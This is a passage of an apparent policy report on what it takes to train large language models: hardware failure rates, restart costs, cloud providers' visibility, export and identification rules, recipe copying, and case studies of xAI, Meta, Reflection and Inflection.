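Meta described the work in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the engineers first had to split the model. They cut each layer into 8 pieces, one for each chip in a server, and divided the stack of layers into 16 stages on different servers. One copy of the model therefore filled 128 chips, and 128 copies trained side by side on different text:

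8 pieces × 16 stages × 128 copies = 16,384 chips

The pieces of a layer exchange results constantly, so they have to stay inside one server, where the links are fastest. The copies can be further apart because they tolerate delays better. Splitting the layers into stages left chips idle while they waited for earlier stages. It also gave the first and last stages extra work, so the engineers removed one layer from each. After this tuning, the chips did useful work at about 40% of their rated speed.

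The engineers also have to prevent network congestion. Meta's network ran at full speed within groups of 3,072 chips but had a seventh of that capacity between groups. Its software split the traffic between any two chips into 16 streams, which could take different routes. Other tools searched for chips that still worked but had become slow, since one slow chip can hold up thousands of others.

Finally, the engineers prepare for breakdowns. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. The chips work in lockstep, so one failure usually stops the whole job. The software then has to find the faulty server, swap in a spare and resume from the last checkpoint. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a team that kept four spare servers for the 60 it was training on.

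### How often a large run breaks down

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and about 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The average time between interruptions was:

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 2,048, like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, would have an eighth as many:

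3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 25 hours

V3's pretraining also took about 54 days, so at this rate it would have stopped about 52 times.

Other runs suggest the true figure could be much better or worse. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects early records, including those of BLOOM and of OPT, which Meta released in 2022. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure for jobs on 1,024 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Meta job with about 32,000 chips.

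| Run | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Scaled to 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 3.5 to 7 days | 16 to 32 hours |
| K2 | 480 | About a week | About 40 hours |
| OPT | 992 | About 8 hours | About 4 hours |
| Meta jobs cited in *TrainMover* | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | About 4 hours |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 25 hours |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 41 hours |

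Some of these records count only hardware faults and others count every stoppage, which explains part of the spread. But the range is tenfold, so the number of chips is a poor guide to how often a run will be interrupted. Hardware quality and maintenance matter at least as much. Between Llama 3 and the later job, Meta cut interruptions from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day, partly by removing malfunctioning chips more aggressively.

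Failures are a much bigger problem on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that with 100,000 chips, something failed every 18 minutes and a restart took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. Meta had to invent a method that restarts only the affected part of the cluster, which raised that share to 80%. A small team is unlikely to need this method, because 25,000 H100s are enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta's ordinary method lost only 3% to 5% of the time on 32,000 H100s.

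### What a breakdown costs

The loss depends mainly on how quickly the job restarts. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so:

share of time lost ≈ (half the checkpoint interval + restart time) ÷ time between interruptions

Suppose a 2,048-chip cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, restarts in 15 minutes and fails every 25 hours. It loses 3% of its time to failures. If the job instead waits an average of four hours for someone to notice and restart it, the loss is 18%. At $2 per GPU-hour the cluster costs almost $100,000 a day, so the delay wastes about $15,000 a day. If bad hardware makes the cluster fail every four hours, it loses 19% of its time even with 15-minute restarts.

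Automation can handle nearly all failures during training. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 recorded days of Llama 3 training. ByteDance's recovery system kept 9,600 chips training productively 97% of the time for three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

Silent errors, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting a fault, are harder to deal with because the model gets worse while the job appears to run normally. Numerical faults, including silent errors, caused 37 interruptions in Meta's later job. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the searches took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. At Meta's rates, a 2,048-chip cluster might have one or two such faults in 54 days. That is too few to occupy a full-time specialist,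 but the team still needs someone (or perhaps an AI agent) who can find them.

### Reka's experience with rented clusters

Meta owned its data centers and wrote much of its own software, while the startup Reka leased clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Yi Tay, who co-founded Reka after working at Google, calls this market a hardware lottery in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (2024). Some clusters had only annoying problems that a few hours of programming could fix, but others failed every few hours and were unusable. Reliability varied widely even among clusters with the same type of chip from the same provider, and Reka had almost no way to tell in advance what it would get.

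Besides the trouble with chips, some clusters had such slow storage that saving a checkpoint timed out, and the whole run slowed down when a colleague moved a large dataset. Providers could also deliver months late, and some accidentally deleted a checkpoint. Reka's staff built their own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed their own file system. At Google, by contrast, someone once forgot to turn off a training run for a 20-billion-parameter model, and it ran for a month without failing. Tay gave much of the credit for this reliability to the hardware team behind Google's chips.

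Reka still trained models with 7 billion and 21 billion parameters and matched GPT-3.5 in less than a year. So a startup could work around bad clusters in 2024, but only if it had people who could write the missing software. Conditions have probably improved since then. Marin's ten staff needed no on-call pagers in 2026, though Arcee lost a couple of days to bugs at its data center.

### What a team can buy or download

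Several kinds of product now cover parts of the job. The first three can support large-scale pretraining, and a team can combine them.

| What the team gets | Work it avoids | Work that remains | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare cluster | Construction, power, cooling and physical repairs | Testing machines, monitoring, storage, recovery and splitting the model | Pretraining at scale |
| Managed cluster | The above, plus finding faulty servers, replacing them and restarting jobs | Splitting the model, tracing silent errors and judging whether training is going well | Pretraining at scale |
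| Open training framework | Writing the code that splits the model and saves checkpoints | Choosing the layout, adapting the code to a new design and debugging | Pretraining at scale, on the team's own or rented chips |
| Training service such as Tinker | Nearly all infrastructure work | Data, tasks, graders and the training method | Fine-tuning only |

Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod, launched in 2023, is a typical managed cluster. It tests the servers during a run, replaces faulty ones and resumes the job from its last checkpoint. This can save a great deal for a customer who would otherwise need overnight staff. But the service can act only on faults it detects. If the loss flattens because of a bad setting, or a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, the customer has to find the cause.

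Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) compares four open training frameworks. Moonshot used Megatron-LM for Kimi K2, and BigScience used DeepSpeed for BLOOM. Both are proven at large scale, but they have 269,000 and 194,000 lines of code, and Hugging Face rates them hard for beginners. TorchTitan has only 9,000 lines and is easier to modify, though it was newer and less thoroughly tested. Hugging Face's own Nanotron has 66,000 lines. Users of the two smaller frameworks still need to understand how to split a model across GPUs.

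A framework doesn't guarantee a smooth training run. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that staff using Nvidia's open NeMo framework had to submit a new job after every error, though it notes that this is easy to automate with the cluster's scheduling software. Hugging Face's experienced team ran into a subtle bug in the code that splits layers across chips, and also had to restart one run after a trillion tokens. Ricursive avoided some of these risks by choosing a simple model that was easy to split.

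Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a training service, in October 2025. The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, sends examples to Tinker and tells it when to calculate a change to the model, apply it, generate text or save the result. Thinking Machines manages the chips, splits the work across them and handles recovery from failures. At launch, customers could choose from a list of open-weight models, and Tinker trained only a small set of added parameters while the original ones stayed fixed. It is therefore useful for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), including reinforcement learning, but it can't create a new base model. A team starting from an open-weight model could use such a service without employing any infrastructure engineers.

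Hugging Face estimates that pretraining a model like Llama 3 now probably takes only two or three people, if they have enough compute. That is plausible for the smaller Llama 3 models, since Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a single full-time employee. But no team of three has shown that it can manage a run as large as the one for the 405-billion-parameter version. That run used nearly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in just the 54 days covered by Meta's failure record, about six times as much as Ricursive's whole pretraining run. Hugging Face also recommends adding people for post-training and for each new kind of data.

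### A lab that rented everything

According to Denain and Wu, the Chinese lab MiniMax used only cloud services for its research and development computing, at a cost of $141 million in the year to September 2025. Z.ai owned and leased some equipment but relied mainly on other companies' clusters.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $141 million buys about 70 million hours, enough to run 8,000 chips for a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes about as many hours. A private group with $141 million would not have to build a data center, but it would have nothing left for experiments.

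MiniMax rented its computing power but still had roughly 385 employees. Almost 290 of them worked in research and development, and the public figures don't show how many of those ran the training systems. MiniMax is good evidence that a lab can do without its own data centers, but weaker evidence that it can do without infrastructure engineers.

### What the provider can see

A covert team that rents chips gives up much of its privacy. Renting 2,048 chips for 54 days at $2 per chip per hour costs about $5.3 million. For an order that large, a provider will normally want a contract and proof that the customer can pay. It therefore knows who signed, which bank account the money came from, how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

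The provider can also recognize the kind of work. The load on a cluster that serves chatbot users varies with the time of day. In pretraining, the chips run at full load for weeks, exchange data at regular intervals and pause together to save checkpoints. During Llama 3's training, tens of thousands of chips sometimes stopped or started at once, changing the data center's power use by tens of megawatts. A cluster of 2,048 H100s is much smaller, but its chips alone draw 1.4 megawatts at 700 watts each. The building's operator would easily notice it switching on and off.

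The provider usually knows less about the model. Contracts and encryption can keep it from reading the customer's data, and many lawful companies run similar jobs. The provider can probably tell that a customer is training a large model, but not how capable the model will be. A service like Tinker can see more because the training examples pass through its machines.

If an agreement required a licence for large training runs, inspectors could compare cloud providers' records with the list of licences. A few large customers would be much easier to check than thousands of small ones. This check depends on honest providers and would miss a group that bought its own chips.

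### Which identification rules are in force

In late 2026, the United States had rules for some customers of AI clouds but apparently did not require providers to identify all of them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a broader proposal in January 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which lists the proposal as not enacted. The public consultation closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step.

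A narrower rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Until then, US export controls did not stop data centers from renting chips remotely to customers in countries that could not legally buy them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) said the rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. Data centers must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on direct and indirect ownership, according to the text quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

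The rule applies to customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Supplying chips for a data center now requires a licence if the supplier knows that the center will provide such a customer with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800:

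12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. The limit is therefore low enough to cover most serious pretraining. It also counts linked data centers together, so a customer can exceed it by using several connected sites. Data centers that already served customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

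A secret team based in the United States or Europe would fall outside this rule unless its ultimate parent was in one of the listed countries. Ordinary sanctions law would still bar US providers from serving people on sanctions lists, but those lists include few of the companies, wealthy individuals or criminal groups that might try to train a model.

Other checks are conditions of individual export licences and bind only the companies those licences cover. Since January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) has required buyers of certain licensed chips in China to screen for unauthorized remote users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes similar case-by-case requirements elsewhere.

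Rules also work only if providers apply them. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If the suspicion is correct, a provider can handle very large orders and still hide the real users from regulators.

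The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but this requirement does little to reveal developers who decide not to report.

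## Is copying a known recipe much easier than advancing the frontier?

A team with a working cluster still has to decide what to run on it, and leading labs use most of their research computing to work that out. A follower can skip much of this search by learning what worked, and in the ideal case would pay only for the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million going to final runs, so perfect copying could have saved roughly 90% of that money.

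### What followers spend on experiments

If followers save that much by copying a known recipe, final training runs should take up a far larger share of research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai than at OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Research computing over one year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
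| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The two Chinese labs published their totals but not the cost of each model. Denain and Wu therefore listed the models each lab had released, allowing three months between spending and release, and estimated the cost of each from its training compute:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

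They didn't know what share of peak speed the GPUs reached or what they cost per hour, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for both. Most values for pretraining fell between 15% and 35% of peak speed and between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.2 million at 35% and $1.50, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00.

For some models they also had to guess the FLOP. Their estimate for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is biased downwards because it excludes the final video runs but leaves the video experiments in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, since its disclosed total leaves out computing on its own equipment.

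MiniMax may therefore be no different from OpenAI, and three companies would be weak evidence even if the figures were exact. MiniMax and Z.ai were also developing their own methods, so their spending doesn't show how little a company could spend if it only copied others. But both companies spent a lot on work other than final training runs.

Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, is a better example of following a known recipe. The developers started from a standard design and their own earlier model. Hugging Face reports that the main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, while more than 100 test runs, a restart and debugging took another 161,280. The whole project therefore used 1.6 times as much GPU time as the main run. The same ratio would be 4.4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI. Because SmolLM3 is small and the count covers only pretraining, 1.6 is probably near the low end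 for a team that wants a strong model.

### Why copying doesn't close a tenfold gap

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can match them. The smaller labs could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distill the leaders' models. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one.

Epoch AI doubts that small labs can be more inventive than large ones. A larger lab can test more ideas and pay more for talent, and OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage of chips does push researchers towards efficient ideas, though, such as DeepSeek's latent attention.

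Copying can be very fast. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, perhaps a tenth of what o1 took, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

Outside language models, a small group of academics took seven months to come close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They knew the outline of its design but not the details of its training. Their program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute. In cases like these, followers benefit just from knowing that a result is possible.

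However, the leaders also learn from their rivals' papers. A follower who learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train a copy, and the leaders would move ahead in that time. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't catch up fully, although a breakthrough could change that. Distillation narrows the gap, but probably not by a factor of ten.

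A statistical study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), supports this conclusion. It separates the effect of compute on exam scores from the effects of shared progress, the developer's own methods and the individual model. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

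The study relies mainly on a single exam, and the balance may have shifted since. Anthropic built some of the leading models of 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and credits better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Some of that gap reflects specialization, but the gap also suggests that even a company with a good recipe doesn't get equally good results every time.

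Epoch AI's argument is about keeping up with a moving frontier, but matching a level that others have already reached is easier. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the usual estimate, a tenfold gap takes about two years to close. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent decline at 16- to 60-fold a year, which would cut the wait to ten months or less. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers have drafted an agreement to halt frontier development. A commenter on the article's LessWrong page objected that the result depends on two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used far more compute than necessary, so later models could match them with much less.

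### Cheap discoveries that pay off at scale

Two studies of where better methods come from seem to disagree about how much compute the search takes.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. Half needed less than about 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could supply in four days. Nine needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these required hundreds of chips to test.

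Barnett also estimates that a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half the innovations. This figure is less certain because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware data. One of those 13 is latent attention, whose experiments would have taken eight H100s a year and a half.

The second study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), measured how much compute each innovation saves. An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed improvements to see how much more compute the models then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only about eight.

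One improvement became more valuable as they increased the compute. This was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its advantage grew from 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, and they project that it reached 352-fold at the scale of 2023. A second improvement, known as Chinchilla scaling, is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. It adds a factor of 3.7. Of the 3,360-fold gain that they can account for, these two make up most on a logarithmic scale:

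log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

The exact figures are uncertain because the projection extends far beyond the model sizes the researchers trained, and the study stops in 2023. They also tested other changes to the transformer together and found that the combined benefit hardly depended on scale.

Both studies can be right because Barnett counted the compute needed to find and first test an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute the idea saves at different model sizes. The transformer is consistent with both findings. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about a day on one H100, but most of the benefit came with models thousands of times larger.

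The expensive part of advancing the frontier is finding out which ideas will keep working at larger scale. The first published rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, from 2020, was wrong partly because OpenAI's researchers had derived it from small models, where the error made little difference. DeepMind's correction, which anyone can now look up for free, came two years later and took about 10²³ FLOP of experiments, some 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper.

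Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute the search took. DeepSeek's own papers account for five of the 36 innovations, and the experiments reported for those five used 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of V3's pretraining compute. The compute behind a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s.

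Labs may also have found so many ideas that work best at scale because they were looking for such ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility, and Barnett expects that researchers with few chips would look for methods that suit small models. If so, a limit on compute would slow progress less than the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Nobody has tested this, since the number of chips at the leading labs has grown almost every year.

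Larger experiments are easier for inspectors to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a cluster of eight H100s to be small enough to be effectively undetectable. A covert team that copies a method someone else has already proved at scale has less need for large tests, so inspectors have little to look for besides the final training run.

### How Ricursive improved a published recipe

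Ricursive Intelligence took the pretraining recipe for Ripple from Ai2's Olmo 3. Ai2 had published a model ladder, a series of small models of increasing size with rules for setting up each one.

Ricursive numbered its versions of the ladder from 1.0 to 1.6. Version 1.0 adopted formulas from StepFun, another AI lab, for the learning rate and how much text the model processes at each step. Version 1.2, which changed where the model rescales the numbers passing between its layers, began to help only at 4 billion parameters. Version 1.4, which added a method called mHC, failed at that size. The later versions added two more published ideas, and the team finally switched to its own code-heavy dataset.

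At 4 billion parameters, the finished recipe matched the Olmo 3 ladder's performance on code with up to 16 times less compute. If that held at Ripple's full size, Olmo's recipe would have needed:

16 × 4.7 × 10²⁴ ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At $2 per GPU-hour on H100s, that is about $105 million of chip time instead of $6.5 million. Ricursive's entire programme cost $32 million, so on this measure the experiments saved several times what they cost. But the measure was how well the model predicts code, and one of the changes was to train it on more code, so the saving for general ability was probably much smaller.

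In its training guide, Hugging Face also recommends starting from a proven design, as Moonshot did when it based Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face's standard test, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, takes a day and a half on eight H100s, which would cost about $600 at $2 per GPU-hour.

But small tests can mislead in both directions. Hugging Face advises dropping any change that hurts a small model, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that some changes might hurt small models and help large ones. A team with only a few chips would never find those changes by itself.

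### Starting from another lab's model

A follower can avoid most of pretraining by building on an open-weight model. Cursor, which develops an AI coding tool, did this with Composer 2 in March 2026. Its researchers took Moonshot's 1.04-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks (Cursor, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

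| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the starting point) | 36.0 | 65.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |

Cursor ran all of these tests with its own software. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' work, and Composer 2 had trained with the same tools, so the 25-point gain probably overstates the general improvement. On the public test, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with its own set-up, almost as high as Composer 2's score. Still, Cursor came close to the best closed models in the one field it targeted, without pretraining the model from scratch.

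It did not do so cheaply. Only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to a Cursor executive quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor has not published the amount, but the earlier Kimi K2 gives a rough idea. It has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

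If K2.5 took at least that much, Cursor added at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same base. *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%, which by the same calculation is at least 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

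Cursor also needed specialists. Its engineers wrote their own low-level code for the chips and found that a faster, less exact form of division made training collapse after about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Cursor ran the practice tasks on a platform that can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual computers in each cluster, and hired Fireworks AI to generate the model's attempts. Cursor didn't have to repeat Moonshot's work because it started from free weights, but the later stages of training still required a capable lab.

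Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. Cursor may be doing this because it reached the limits of someone else's base model, or because it gained access to far more chips.

### What labs keep to themselves

Cursor published its training method in detail, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the extra pretraining and fine-tuning data among the things the company did not disclose. Many open-weight developers also publish their methods but not their data, and the closed labs reveal much less. Developers usually leave out the data mixture, the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and the experiments that failed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that some improvements work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and agent software, so a rival could learn about them and still gain nothing.

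Secrecy about data may hold followers back more than secrecy about model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Each model used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models and that many design changes matter mainly because they make large runs possible. The datasets were all public, so a follower can get the 12-fold gain by downloading them, but nobody outside the leading labs knows how much better their private data is.

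There is no systematic record of how long secrets last. Reasoning models spread within months, but OpenAI had publicly shown what o1 could do, so rivals knew what to aim for. Outsiders can't see a data filter or a stable training setting in the finished product, so either could stay secret for much longer.

Researchers who gossip or change jobs spread some of this knowledge. A former employee can explain how a filter works or which experiments failed, and that could save a new team months. But the new team would still have to rebuild the dataset and the graded tasks.

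## Can money make up for a missing organization?

A large company or a billionaire could hire many experienced researchers at once and buy the chips. Several sponsors have tried this since 2023. They could sign contracts and recruit in public, so a covert sponsor with the same money would probably do worse.

### xAI's fast start

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with 11 co-founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Microsoft. In 2024 the company raised about $12 billion and installed 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months. That many chips can complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month.

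xAI trained Grok 3 on this cluster and released it in February 2025. The model immediately took first place in a popular ranking based on users' votes, which meant Musk had reached the frontier in 19 months.

The chips alone would have cost $3 billion, assuming $30,000 each, and Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and its successor were probably inefficient for their size. xAI also had to build a large organization, which included about 1,500 data annotators by September 2025.

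The lead didn't last. In October 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) put xAI in a second tier with Google, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. At least half of xAI's co-founders had left by then. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, rents data-center capacity to Anthropic, Google and other rivals, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026). A shortage of chips therefore probably isn't holding xAI back.

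### Meta's failure and recovery

Meta already had money, chips and thousands of engineers when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics widely panned the model, as Kahn (2026) recalls in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that it had raised some published scores by testing specialized versions it never released.

That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data vendor Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI unit. It offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. The new team spent nine months rebuilding the pretraining system. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), tests on small models showed that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Maverick has 17 billion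 active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens:

6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The new recipe would therefore need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Some of that reduction came from progress across the whole field, but it suggests that Llama 4's problems were due more to a poor recipe than to a lack of chips.

Muse Spark, the first model from the rebuilt unit, came out in April 2026 and placed fourth on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Life After Llama*. It was weaker at coding and long agent tasks, but it led on a difficult health test after Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its training data. Money can therefore buy ability in a chosen field fairly directly. Weiss (2026) notes in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that a July update still trailed the best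 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard.

Meta reached the frontier in October with Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full, which it trained at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data center, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.

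Meta's recovery took 16 months from the Scale deal. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $145 billion, about twice the previous year's. Very few private sponsors could pay that. Meta bought new leadership and a better recipe, but it already had data centers and had trained several generations of large models.

### Reflection AI's first model

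Reflection AI had much less to build on. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in March 2024 to make coding agents. Antonoglou told Turing Post (2026) that the company needed a powerful base model for reinforcement learning and that Llama 4 wasn't strong enough, so Reflection decided to train its own. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 and reportedly another $2.5 billion the next spring. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that it had about 60 employees in the fall of 2025 and 230 by July 2026.

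In June 2026 Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month from July through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026):

$150 million × 42 months = $6.3 billion

Reflection had raised only about $4.6 billion, but the contract let either side leave early. After three months, either could give 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment was about six months, or at most $900 million. A second deal, with the cloud provider Nebius, was worth $1 billion.

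Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam, on October 16. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam's reinforcement learning alone took four weeks on 10,500 GB300s. That is about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, it would cost $35 million, which is more than the whole programme behind Ricursive's Ripple cost.

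According to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), Beam did about as well in Reflection's own tests as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai had already replaced. Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, placing it tenth among open-weight models, the best of which scored 46. It was a respectable first model about a year after Reflection announced its new plan, but it was far from the frontier.

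Reflection may also have struggled to hire the most experienced people. FutureSearch later counted roughly 320 employees but could identify few senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The leading labs pay heavily to keep such people, and non-compete agreements can delay a move by 6 to 12 months. But Turing Post describes a strong team that had worked on Gemini and other leading models, so the company had plenty of talent below the most senior level.

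### A good model and a lost team

Inflection AI shows how quickly a sponsor can lose a team. Its founders included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and had only about 70 employees. In March 2024 it announced Inflection-2.5, which it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology.

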